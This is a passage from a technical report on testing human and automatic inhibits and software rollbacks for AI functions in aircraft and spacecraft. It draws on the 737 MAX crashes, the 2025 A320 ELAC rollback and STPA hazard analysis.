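The tests therefore did not include a false angle-of-attack reading. On the real aircraft, such a reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The airline crews had to pick out the problem that had been clear to the simulator pilots from among several.

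Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one throughout the flight. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft's nose lifted for take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it up again, and about five seconds later MCAS repeated the movement. The crew then extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, and retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly.

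A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight with the same sensor fault. After several trim movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, and the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight.

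On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false reading. It told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than its right. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS movement, which lasted nine seconds. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim.

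The crew discussed the cutout switches and, based on the flight data, appear to have used them. By then they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, so someone had probably turned the trim motor back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A memorised procedure existed for cutting power to the stabiliser trim, and the first Lion Air crew's flight showed that the cutout switches worked. But the crew recognised the problem only after several stabiliser movements, and the captain restored power once before leaving it off. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It also acknowledged that design, training, operation and experience can all affect how a crew responds. The NTSB relied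 on preliminary accident reports, so its account is stronger evidence about the flaw in the simulator tests than about the full causes of either crash.

On the Ethiopian flight, the crew apparently reached the correct control and used it, but the aircraft was already hard to fly. An exercise timed only until the pilot operates the switch would have counted this as a success, and it could miss the same problem with an AI function.

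### How the guidance on pilot response has changed

Other manufacturers besides Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) reviews the findings of official inquiries. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait after a malfunction during a test flight for at least one second to represent recognition, then for one to three seconds to represent reaction, before they respond. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an inquiry into the 737 MAX's certification, manufacturers seemed to have turned this guidance into a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

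The inquiry found no studies that supported the guidance's pilot response times. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects none. FAA studies of general aviation pilots had recorded responses that took many seconds and sometimes many minutes. A NASA study of airline pilots had also found substantially longer times than the guidance, even for events the pilots expected.

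In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that it develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 119 prohibits the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner type unless the applicant has used realistic pilot response times based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. According to an FAA presentation (FAA, 2021), the prohibition begins only on the day after the agency issues the necessary regulations. At the time of the presentation, the FAA was just starting a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

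Progress after that was slow. An advisory committee had recommended using multiple failures and the skills expected of ordinary crews. FAA (2022) replied in August that it would evaluate its existing rules, policies and industry standards. In December it published a draft revision of *System Design and Analysis* (2022), its main guidance on system safety. In May 2023, GAMA still found no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crew behaviour in a hazard assessment.

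Most of the later work is about which pilots should take part. An FAA notice now covers the use of airline pilots in its own evaluations. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gives detailed advice on choosing crews, but its references still include the FAA paragraphs with the one-second recognition time and the one-to-three-second reaction time. An assessor in 2026 should therefore ask for the measurements behind any assumed response time, even one from official guidance.

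### Designing a crew exercise

A crew exercise should introduce the fault where it would begin in service. To test the runway function, the team could corrupt the camera picture and let the error pass through the network, the flight management system and the alerts. Simply turning the nose of the simulated aircraft would repeat the weakness of the MCAS tests. The exercise should also let the fault disturb any other equipment it would affect in service, because competing alerts make it harder for pilots to choose the right procedure.

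The team must introduce the failure without warning. Pilots in a simulator know that something may go wrong, so the team needs to include uneventful runs and unrelated faults, and vary the timing, to keep them from guessing what will fail and when. GAMA advises training crews enough to operate the equipment, but warns that emphasizing one alert too much will lead them to expect it.

A team could test how much expectation matters by borrowing the design of *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, in which 20 pilots practised the same kind of stall recovery both when they expected the stall and when it surprised them. Comparing each pilot's performance in the two conditions removes much of the effect of differences in skill between pilots.

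Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) distinguish surprise from startle. Startle may impair a pilot's performance through stress, while surprise may impair it because the pilot has to work out what is happening. In a simulator, they gave pilots an extra listening task to measure how well the pilots could still process information. An exercise for an AI inhibit should include both startle and surprise, because a sudden alarm may startle a crew, while a model that smoothly steers the wrong way may only surprise them.

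The test crews should resemble the people who will operate the vehicle. Cardosi and colleagues say that professional test pilots are not the best guide to how ordinary pilots will behave, because experts diagnose problems differently. GAMA recommends including pilots close to the minimum experience for the aircraft as well as pilots with more than 3,000 hours. It excludes development test pilots who helped design the system or write the scenarios. It allows a briefed pilot to play one crew member, which gives the test team more control. However, the exercise then measures one person's response and shows little about how two unprepared pilots would work together.

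The 2020 Act requires manufacturers to include foreign pilots in operational evaluations, but several FAA staff interviewed by Cardosi and colleagues objected that the agency does not control these pilots' training and could not tell what a failure meant. Cardosi and colleagues add that a more varied group produces more varied results, so the test needs more pilots. This is a fair practical objection, but if those pilots will fly the aircraft, the safety argument has to cover their slower or different responses.

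GAMA's target is three to five crews, with more than three for designs that are highly novel, complex or integrated, as most AI functions would be. If one crew in five would respond too late, even a test with five crews has about a one-in-three chance of missing the problem.

The team should report every response time, including those of crews who never responded correctly. Cardosi and colleagues describe a simulator study by Dehais and colleagues in which controllers told pilots to speed up and descend, and the automation levelled the aircraft to prevent excessive speed. Only 7 of 16 pilots assessed the situation correctly and slowed down, with an average reaction time of 18 seconds. A reader who saw only that average would not know that it excluded more than half of the pilots. When the display showed that an input would conflict with the automation, all the pilots responded correctly and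 sooner.

An average response time can mislead even if every crew responds. If eight crews take 6 seconds each and two take 40, the average is 12.8 seconds. That looks safe for a vehicle that reaches its limit after 15 seconds, but two of the ten crews responded too late.

The fault should also stay active after the first intervention, so that the automation can attempt to re-engage whenever its logic permits. The team should record each attempt, how fully the crew countered it and whether the vehicle ended up further from safety than before. A crew that is good at correcting a single movement can still fail when the movements repeat. If the crew fully counters each movement 95% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 36% chance of countering 20 in a row. Fatigue would probably reduce that further.

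Crews learn from repeating the exercise, so only their first exposure shows how an unprepared crew responds. GAMA also warns that repeated, demanding failures can tire pilots, reduce their confidence or teach them a response that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly. Later runs help establish the best a practised crew can do, and the team should report them separately.

Nobody with an interest in the result should coach the crews. In December 2020, the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilot reaction times to an MCAS failure during the 737 MAX's recertification. A hint about which switch to use spares pilots most of the noticing and deciding that the test is supposed to measure.

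### Warnings that buy time

An alert that predicts a problem can let the pilot start responding earlier. Cardosi and colleagues also describe early simulations of a collision-avoidance system, in which pilots took between one and seven seconds to respond to an instruction to climb or descend. With a later prototype that warned them of the other aircraft 40 seconds beforehand, pilots responded in under two seconds on average. They received several such instructions during the simulation, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

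Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, developed a predictive alert for test pilots who need to know when to abort a manoeuvre. In their example, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, in an aircraft whose exact characteristics are unknown. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The alert works as follows:

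1. Before the flight, engineers simulate the manoeuvre with many plausible versions of the aircraft until they have 50 unsafe runs.
2. During the flight, a simple model uses the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The monitor compares that prediction with safe and unsafe examples from the simulations and gives it a score.
4. If the score is closer to the unsafe examples than a calibrated threshold allows, the monitor alerts the pilot.

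The calibration uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that does not assume the data follow a particular distribution. Engineers choose a miss rate ε, the largest acceptable share of unsafe runs that get no timely alert. They rank the scores of the *N* unsafe examples and use the score in position *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since *k* cannot exceed *N*, 50 examples cannot support a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2%. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would need at least 999 unsafe examples.

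Feldman and colleagues trained the monitor on 10 sets of simulated runs and tested it on 500 trajectories. Its measured miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. It also raised fewer alerts in safe runs than most alternatives, although a simpler score based directly on predicted sideways acceleration did better. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft falls within the range of aircraft simulated.

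The method guarantees a timely alert, but nobody tested it with pilots, so whether they could abort in time is unknown. A quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to react to a single expected signal, and the FAA's test guidance allows at least a full second for recognition alone. A longer warning would require predicting further ahead, which is usually less accurate and leads to more false alerts. This manoeuvre takes about two seconds, so a four-second warning would have to come before the pilot began it. The present version is better suited to triggering an automatic abort. To make it useful to a pilot, engineers would first have to measure how long pilots take to respond, then base the warning time on the slower responses.

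### Operators on the ground

A remote operator goes through the same four steps, but information has to travel from the vehicle and a command has to travel back. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go through a geostationary satellite, so the round trip adds about half a second. This delay matters little to someone who needs eight seconds to decide whether to stop a function. It matters more to an operator who steers by hand, because each correction responds to where the vehicle was a moment ago. For a spacecraft at Mars, a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, so an operator on Earth cannot stop anything that happens quickly.

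Testers should use the longest delay the link to the vehicle may have in service and time the response with an onboard clock. They should also check what happens when a stop command arrives late. A command that was safe when the operator sent it may halt a drone over people or turn off a thruster halfway through a necessary manoeuvre.

If the link fails completely, the operator has formal authority but no effective authority. The vehicle must then follow a plan that engineers chose in advance. NASA's drone, for example, flew to an assigned landing point when it lost the pilot's radio link. The designer must decide how long the vehicle waits before it treats the link as lost, and what controls it during and after the wait. If the suspect model flies the lost-link route, nobody can inhibit it.

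A useful exercise would cut the link just after the model begins to fail and, in another run, after the operator sends the stop command but before confirmation arrives. The team should also cut each direction separately. An operator who can't send commands can only watch, and one who receives no data may stop a healthy model or assume that a failed one has stopped. When the link returns, the team should check whether the model resumes control without approval.

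Many spacecraft have a more predictable version of this problem because operators can reach them only when they pass over a ground station. Suppose a satellite orbits every 95 minutes and has a ten-minute contact on each orbit. A fault at a random time has an 89% chance of starting outside contact. The wait for contact averages 38 minutes over all faults and can be as long as 85. With a single station, the real gaps are often longer because the Earth turns under the orbit, so the satellite doesn't pass over the station on every orbit.

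If a faulty command leaves the satellite drifting at 0.1 m/s towards another spacecraft 200 metres away, the satellite will reach it in about 33 minutes, ignoring the effects of orbital motion. The average wait for a contact is longer than that. Extra ground stations or relay satellites would shorten the wait, but the operators must also download and understand the data, send a command and confirm the result before the contact ends. An exercise should therefore start some faults near the end of a contact and others between contacts.

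### When the inhibit has to be automatic

A person can serve as the inhibit only if

link delay + time to notice, understand, decide and act + recovery time < time to violation.

The response time in this condition should be that of the slowest crews the safety argument has to cover. If they would miss the deadline, an automatic mechanism has to intervene first, even if the average crew would respond in time. The same applies if the vehicle operates out of contact, has to remain safe after losing its link, or has nobody supervising it, as at EASA's Level 3.

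An automatic system must also have the authority to intervene if the person cannot see the error. A remote operator whose only position display comes from the faulty model has nothing to check it against, so more time would not help. The designer could add an independent source of information, but if the operator still needs too long to interpret it, an onboard monitor will have to use it instead.

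An operator can still do the slower work of examining the data after an automatic inhibit and deciding whether the model may resume control. If the inhibit is latched, this decision can wait for the next ground contact, provided the backup controller can keep the spacecraft safe until then.

Pilots' response times still matter when the automatic system hands them control. The X-62A steadies itself before its safety pilot takes over, and even a pilot who expects the handover needs a moment. If the slower crews in an exercise take 35 seconds to understand their situation, the backup controller has to keep the aircraft safe for at least that long.

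## How a rollback works

In a rollback, loading the earlier version usually takes hours, but establishing that the newer version is at fault can take weeks. A test that times only the loading can therefore underestimate how long a rollback takes.

### The chain and who decides

| Step | What happens | Who decides, for an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew reports, flight data or a rise in inhibits reveal abnormal behaviour | The operator, which reports the event and can withdraw the aircraft |
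| Attribute | Engineers establish that the installed version contributes to the problem | The manufacturer, while accident investigators reach their own findings |
| Order | Operators receive instructions and a deadline | The manufacturer writes the instructions, and the regulator can make them compulsory |
| Load | Mechanics install an earlier, approved package | The operator, which schedules the work within the deadline |
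| Verify | Mechanics read back the installed version and run the required tests | The maintenance organisation |
| Return to service | An authorised person releases the aircraft | The maintenance organisation, then the operator |

An aircraft operator can always stop using the system on its own authority, by keeping the aircraft on the ground or telling crews not to use an optional function. But it can't install any earlier version it likes, because the aircraft's approval covers only certain combinations of hardware and software. No airworthiness authority oversees a spacecraft in flight, so the mission's operator usually makes all of these decisions, often with the manufacturer's engineers.

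A regulator can also respond to a bad version without ordering a rollback. In May 2022 EASA issued an emergency directive for the Airbus A350 after the flight-control computers on one aircraft classed both elevator actuators as faulty. Investigators traced this to incorrect instructions in a new software standard, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness' *EASA EAD*. EASA first changed the flight manual and the list of equipment that must work before departure.

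Rare faults take a long time to detect. Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears once in 100,000 flights, and a fleet of 500 aircraft makes 2,000 flights a day. The fault will first appear after 50 days on average. If the operator installs the update on only 50 aircraft at first, the average rises to 500 days. A staged introduction limits how many aircraft have the fault, but the trial period can easily end before anyone sees it.

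When an AI function has a monitor, the operator can count inhibits. If they become more frequent after an update, the operator has a warning before anything serious happens, but the count covers only the errors that the monitor can detect.

### The Airbus A320 case of 2025

The November 2025 rollback of flight-control software on the Airbus A320 family shows every step of the process, although the software used no machine learning. Each aircraft has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which send commands to the surfaces that control pitch and roll.

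On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to preliminary NTSB findings reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the descent after four to five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation authority BEA, relays a US notification that the event probably occurred while control was passing from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other.

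JetBlue first treated the event as a part failure. Its technical staff used the flight data to identify the second ELAC as the cause, and mechanics replaced it. The new unit passed its test, and the airline cleared the system for service. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) quotes the airline's defect report, which does not mention a change of software version. The aircraft was flying again by 5 November, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

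JetBlue's decision was reasonable given what it knew. One computer had reported a pitch fault, and the replacement worked. But a test after maintenance shows only that the new unit works at that moment, so it can't reveal a rare weakness in software that thousands of other aircraft share. The manufacturer is better able to find one because it knows the design and can compare versions.

On 28 November Airbus sent operators an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). Airbus had found that one type of the computer, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software standard L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus told operators to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight.

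EASA made this compulsory the same day with its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November. The agency skipped its usual consultation. It allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA issued a matching emergency directive on 28 November.

### How firmly the cause is known

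Airbus, EASA and the NTSB have described the cause with different degrees of confidence. Airbus told operators that its investigation had found a vulnerability that earlier ELAC B standards did not have. EASA called a malfunction of the affected computer a "possible contributing factor" in both of its directives, and in a later notice referred to a susceptibility that a software update had introduced. The NTSB recorded that Airbus had identified a concern with the software design as a possible contributing factor, and kept its own investigation open.

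The investigation was still open in May 2026, when Daniels, who helped write the airborne software guidance DO-178C, discussed what might have happened in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. Airliners deal with this mainly through redundancy, so that healthy channels outvote or replace the corrupted one. Developers can also protect critical values by having the software keep several copies and compare them. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection of its own. He says this is a guess, as Airbus had released no further information.

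A rollback doesn't require a full explanation of the fault. Airbus and EASA needed good reason to believe that L104 had the weakness and that L103+ did not. They could work out the exact mechanism later because L103+ was already approved and had a service record. Understanding the mechanism matters more for the developers of the next version, who have to know what to avoid.

Responsibility for attribution can also be split between companies. Thales makes the ELAC, but told Reuters that software outside its responsibility supported the function in question (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). An AI model may similarly come from a different company than the computer or the aircraft. An assessor should therefore ask who can obtain the recorded data and compare versions, and whether the contracts allow that work to start immediately.

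### Hours to reload, weeks to decide

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*, reported that most could receive a simple update from the cockpit, but that about 1,000 older ones could not. For computers that accepted new software on the aircraft, the work went as follows:

1. Mechanics read the part numbers of both ELACs to find out which standard each contained.
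2. They opened and secured one computer's circuit breaker and loaded L103+ onto the other.
3. They read that computer's part number again to confirm the change.
4. They closed the breaker and repeated the process with the computers' roles reversed.

Airbus allowed three work-hours per aircraft. Some ELACs could not accept new software on the aircraft, and some aircraft lacked the means to load it. In either case, mechanics had to replace both units with ones that already contained L103+. Such a rollback depends on the supply of spare computers as well as mechanics' time.

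In the United States, far fewer aircraft needed work than the directives covered. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that its order covered 2,007 US-registered aircraft and that about 550 of them might need a change. American Airlines initially identified about 340 of its aircraft as needing work and expected it to take around two hours on many of them, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*. If an airline can work on 20 aircraft at once, 340 two-hour jobs take 34 hours, so the reload time for one aircraft is a poor guide to when the last one will be finished.

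Even so, 29 days passed between the JetBlue event and the order. If Airbus had halved the reload time, the last aircraft would have been safe perhaps a day sooner, whereas halving the investigation would have saved two weeks. In 29 days, the hypothetical fleet above would make 58,000 flights with the suspect version installed.

Airbus was not necessarily slow, because investigators had to recover flight data, examine the computers at a Thales plant in France and distinguish a software weakness from a hardware failure, all from one brief event. Operators need an interim measure during such a delay. Airlines could not switch off the elevator computers while they waited, but many AI functions are optional. An operator could inhibit an automatic taxiing function across its fleet on the day of the first event, and decide on a rollback when the evidence is better. If the aircraft can't fly safely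 without the function, grounding may be the only interim measure.

### What came back with the earlier version

Airbus designed L104 to help protect against in-flight loss of control, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. The reversion removed that protection from the affected aircraft, so it exchanged one risk for another. Airbus and EASA evidently judged that the vulnerability was worse than losing the protection.

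L103+ had itself fixed an earlier defect. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2022-0028* (2022) required it for the A320neo family, the versions with newer engines. Simulations had shown that the aircraft might respond badly at lift-off if two or three airspeed probes gave the same wrong reading, though this had never happened in operation. The directive covered standards L98 to L103, so aircraft could safely return to L103+ but not to L103.

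Returning an aircraft to L103 in 2025 would have restored the old defect without the precautions that once made up for it. Before L103+ existed, crews had followed a temporary procedure with stricter speed checks during take-off. EASA told operators to remove that procedure once they had installed L103+.

Version names are easy to confuse under pressure. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) named L104 as the version to install, when it was the version EASA had ordered operators to remove. Mechanics were less likely to make this mistake because Airbus required them to read back the full part number after loading the software.

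EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July 2026. The new directive kept the reversion and the ban on reinstalling L104 in affected aircraft, but listed the exact part numbers and allowed later ELACs that Airbus considers eligible. It also gave operators seven days from 22 July to amend the flight manual, eight months after the deadline for the software. Airbus had sent operators a notice about flight operations on 29 November, so crews were probably informed in the meantime.

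The parts catalogue, which mechanics use to check which parts may replace others, contained restrictions that conflicted with the reversion. Airbus told mechanics to disregard those restrictions until it could amend the catalogue. Rules that normally stop someone from installing an old part can obstruct an authorised rollback, so a team should find them before an emergency.

### Reverting a learned model as one set

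Airbus could identify the earlier ELAC standard by a part number. Rolling back a learned model requires reverting at least six items together, because the weights file is only one of the things that determine how the function behaves.

| Item | What can go wrong if it stays at the newer version |
|---|---|
| Network weights | The faulty behaviour remains |
| Pre-processing | The restored network receives images unlike those it learned from |
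| Monitor thresholds | The monitor stops safe output or lets unsafe output through |
| Input calibration | The restored network misreads a camera's position or a sensor's scale |
| Operating limits | Crews use the function in conditions that the earlier network can't handle |
| Crew procedures | Pilots expect alerts, limits or handovers that no longer apply |

If each of the six items has an old and a new version, there are 64 possible combinations. The developer has probably tested only two of them, the complete old set and the complete new set. A partial rollback mixes old and new versions in a combination that nobody has assessed, even though every item in it was once approved.

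Suppose a network estimates distance from the centreline, and a monitor compares its estimate with an accurate independent measurement ten times a second. The newer network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, so engineers set the monitor to count any difference above 1.6 metres as a warning. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this produces a false warning about every 26 minutes.

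The operator then restores an older network, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, but keeps the 1.6-metre threshold. False warnings now occur about every two seconds. Requiring several warnings in a row before intervening would help, but interventions could still repeatedly take control from the network even though it performs exactly as it did when it was approved. Keeping a newer, looser threshold when the older monitor had a tighter one is more dangerous, because the monitor would be slower to catch the older network's errors.

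A rollback should also restore the operating limits of the earlier version. For example, a better network might justify extending the 2:30 p.m. limit on He and Schumann's runway-tracking system to 6 p.m. If the operator later restored the first network but forgot to restore the 2:30 limit, crews would use it in afternoon shadows that were known to make it fail.

A rollback is harder when the hardware has changed, because loading the old software doesn't restore the old hardware. If an airline has fitted new cameras since the earlier approval, the old network has never processed images from them, and the old pre-processing may not produce the images the network needs. The developer then has to test the old network with the new cameras before anyone can call it a fallback.

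Because engineers can't search a learned model's weights for a faulty instruction, they can instead look for the cause of a failure by replaying the recorded inputs through both the old and new versions and comparing the outputs. If the new version steers wrongly and the old one does not, they have good evidence for a rollback, though both may fail on some other input. This test works only if the aircraft saved the inputs in enough detail. A recording of just the final steering command would show that something went wrong, but engineers couldn't use it to test the old version on the same scene.

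### Other ways a rollback can fail

An earlier version may be incompatible with equipment that has changed since that version was last used. It may rely on a message format that another computer no longer sends, or lack a response that a newer monitor requires. The worst incompatibilities are those that let the model run, because they are harder to notice than a failure to start. For example, a model that interprets feet as metres will run but give wrong answers.

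Fleets can also end up with mixed versions, sometimes by design. Airbus's alert about L104 covered all affected A320neo-family models, but it covered older-engine aircraft only if they had upturned wingtips called sharklets or a particular load-alleviation setting. Other older-engine aircraft could keep L104 even though it was prohibited on the aircraft the alert covered. EASA also had to forbid operators from modifying an unaffected aircraft into an affected configuration.

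In a mixed fleet, crews who move between aircraft may find that the same function has different limits from one flight to the next. Engineers can learn little about any one version from the event rate for the whole fleet. The operator needs a record of the full set installed on each aircraft, updated whenever that set changes. During a rollback, the operator should be able to tell at any moment which aircraft are still waiting to be rolled back.

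A rollback is impossible without a usable copy of the earlier version. Retraining on the old data is a poor substitute, because small differences in the random starting point, the order of the examples or the computing hardware can produce different weights, and the resulting model would need its own approval. Developers should store the exact approved files and the tools and keys needed to load them, and test the stored copy from time to time.

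Rapid retraining makes it easier to roll back to the wrong version. If engineers retrain a model daily, as they did on the X-62A, yesterday's version may contain the same fault as today's and may have had little testing. The rollback target should be the last version with adequate evidence behind it, even if that means skipping many newer ones. Package signing lets a computer check where software came from, but not whether an old version is suitable. An attacker may try to exploit this by reinstalling a genuine version with a known weakness.

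### Fallback images on spacecraft

Spacecraft designers usually store more than one *image*, a complete copy of the software, on board because nobody can plug a loader into a satellite in orbit. A small start-up program in permanent memory chooses which image to run. The normal image can change during the mission, but the fallback image stays in protected memory, where routine updates can't overwrite it.

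A cautious update might work as follows:

1. Operators upload the new image to spare memory and check that it arrived intact.
2. They tell the computer to start it once, on trial.
3. If the new image runs properly and operators confirm it within a set time, it becomes the normal one.
4. If it crashes or no confirmation arrives, the computer restarts with the previous image or the fallback.

The fallback usually only points the solar panels at the Sun, keeps the temperature within limits and listens for commands. It does not need to contain the learned model, and is easier to verify without it. Once the spacecraft is stable, operators can restore the last approved model.

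Storing that model on board saves time because one short command can start an approved package that is already in memory. Uploading a 50-megabyte package at 64 kilobits a second would take 104 minutes of contact. The satellite in the earlier example, with ten minutes of contact per orbit, would need 11 contacts spread over nearly 16 hours.

A fallback must not depend on the part that has failed, as NASA's Mars rover Spirit showed in January 2004. The rover began restarting over and over because of a problem with the file system in its flash memory, and every normal start tried to use that file system again. Engineers regained control by commanding the rover to start without it and work from temporary memory, then cleared and reformatted the flash. Spirit used a protected startup procedure rather than an older software version, but a fallback image needs the same independence from the failed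 part.

The usual trigger for automatic fallback is a *watchdog*, a timer that restarts the computer if the software stops responding. A learned model can produce dangerous output while still responding normally, so the watchdog would not trigger a fallback. Either a separate monitor has to check the output, or the trial has to end unless someone on the ground confirms that the results are good.

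The fallback can also become outdated. After years in orbit, a thruster may have failed or a sensor may have drifted. Software frozen before launch won't account for either unless it reads its settings from a separate file that operators keep up to date. That file needs protection too, since one bad entry could disable both the normal image and the fallback.

### What a rollback exercise should time and check

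The exercise should begin before the team knows that a rollback is necessary. An organiser can install a deliberately defective model on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, where real flight computers run in a simulated vehicle, and send the resulting reports and recordings to the people who would receive them in service. In some runs, the problem should have another cause, such as a dirty lens or a failing sensor. Otherwise the team will learn to blame the newest version every time, and the exercise won't test whether they can avoid unnecessary rollbacks.

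The organiser should record separate times for:

- the first abnormal event in the data until someone raises a concern
- that concern until the team names the faulty version
- the finding until someone with authority orders the reversion
- the order until the first vehicle is ready, and until the last one is
- the order until every crew has the right limits and procedures

A single total would not show which of these is slow. The A320 figures suggest that the second will often take the longest, so an exercise that starts with "version 7 is bad, restore version 6" skips most of the problem. The organiser should also ask what the fleet does in the meantime, and whether crews can safely operate with the function inhibited for a month.

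The team should test loading with the stored package, tools and staff it would rely on in a real emergency. It should cut the power halfway through one load, try to load the wrong version in another, and leave one of two redundant computers unchanged in a third. In each case, the vehicle should block its own return to service until someone corrects the fault.

Reading back a version number confirms which file is present. To check behaviour, the team can replay a fixed set of recorded inputs and compare the outputs with those saved when the version was approved. The outputs should match exactly or within a tolerance set beforehand. The replay should start at the camera or sensor, because one that starts at the network would miss errors in pre-processing or calibration.

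The team then has to test the inhibit again with the restored set. The monitor's thresholds have changed along with the model, so a successful test with the newer version is weak evidence that the older pair works. Finally, an inspector should pick several vehicles at random and compare all six items with the approved list, including the manual that the crew would use.

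## How assessors turn hazards into test scenarios

Assessors design a test scenario by first establishing how the vehicle could injure someone, then finding the failures that could lead to that injury, and finally deciding which fault to inject, where and for how long. A team that starts by choosing the fault may end up testing whatever is easiest to stage.

### From the aircraft's hazards to the network's failures

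In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list a system's functions, consider how each could fail, and rate the effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Paul and colleagues did this for the runway-alignment function, whose three networks estimate the aircraft's position from camera images. In the failures they found, the output either disappears or is wrong.

| Level | Output disappears | Output is wrong |
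|---|---|---|
| Whole function | No lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| Three perception subsystems together | No correction data from any of them | Misleading correction data from the combined set |
| One network | The input filter rejects unfamiliar pictures, so the network produces nothing | The network misreads pictures with ordinary noise or distortion |

They rated all four failures in the first two rows as catastrophic during landing, so inhibiting a network that gives wrong output only replaces a catastrophic failure in the right-hand column with one in the left. A test team therefore can't count stopping the bad output as a success.

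The bottom row shows where the trouble could start. A network lacks *robustness* if it gives wrong answers when a picture contains ordinary disturbances that were absent from its training data. *Out-of-distribution* input differs from what the network saw in training, and Paul and colleagues give recalibrated sensors and changed processing units as possible causes. Routine maintenance could therefore stop the function from producing output, because if mechanics recalibrated all three cameras on the same visit, all three filters might reject their pictures at once.

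An assessor could draw two more scenarios from the design's failure warning, which requires all three inputs to disagree for ten consecutive cycles. In the first, two networks produce the same wrong value, so the requirement does not call for a warning. In the second, one filter has rejected its picture and the remaining two networks disagree, and the wording leaves unclear whether a warning is required. The assessor could stage both cases without knowing how the networks work internally.

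### Unsafe control actions

Paul and colleagues describe their list of failures as representative, not exhaustive. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a more systematic way to look for the rest. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out the method for engineers who want to use it on real projects. It has four steps:

1. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
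2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers send commands and receive feedback.
3. They examine each command for *unsafe control actions*.
4. They work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about or how a safe one could fail to take effect.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may give it when it is dangerous, fail to give it when it is needed, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

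*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives an example with conventional software. As a spacecraft descends to land, its legs unfold and vibrate. The vibration produces a touchdown signal, so the computer wrongly registers a landing and switches off the thrusters, and the spacecraft crashes. The unsafe control action is the command to switch off the thrusters in the air. The loss scenario is the chain from the vibration to the false landing reading, and a tester has to reproduce that chain to find out whether the software can withstand it.

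Many loss scenarios involve no unsafe command. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, analysed an AI system that searches internal reports at the Aerospace Corporation for risks. They found 69 loss scenarios that began with an unsafe control action and 86 that did not. In many of the 86, something failed to carry out a command or carried it out badly. The system was an office tool, so the proportions may not apply to aircraft, but the distinction still applies. A monitor can send a correct inhibit command that never reaches the switch, and a test that records only the command would miss the failure.

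A long list of scenarios can still have gaps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check whether the set is complete.

### Analysing the monitor and switch as well as the model

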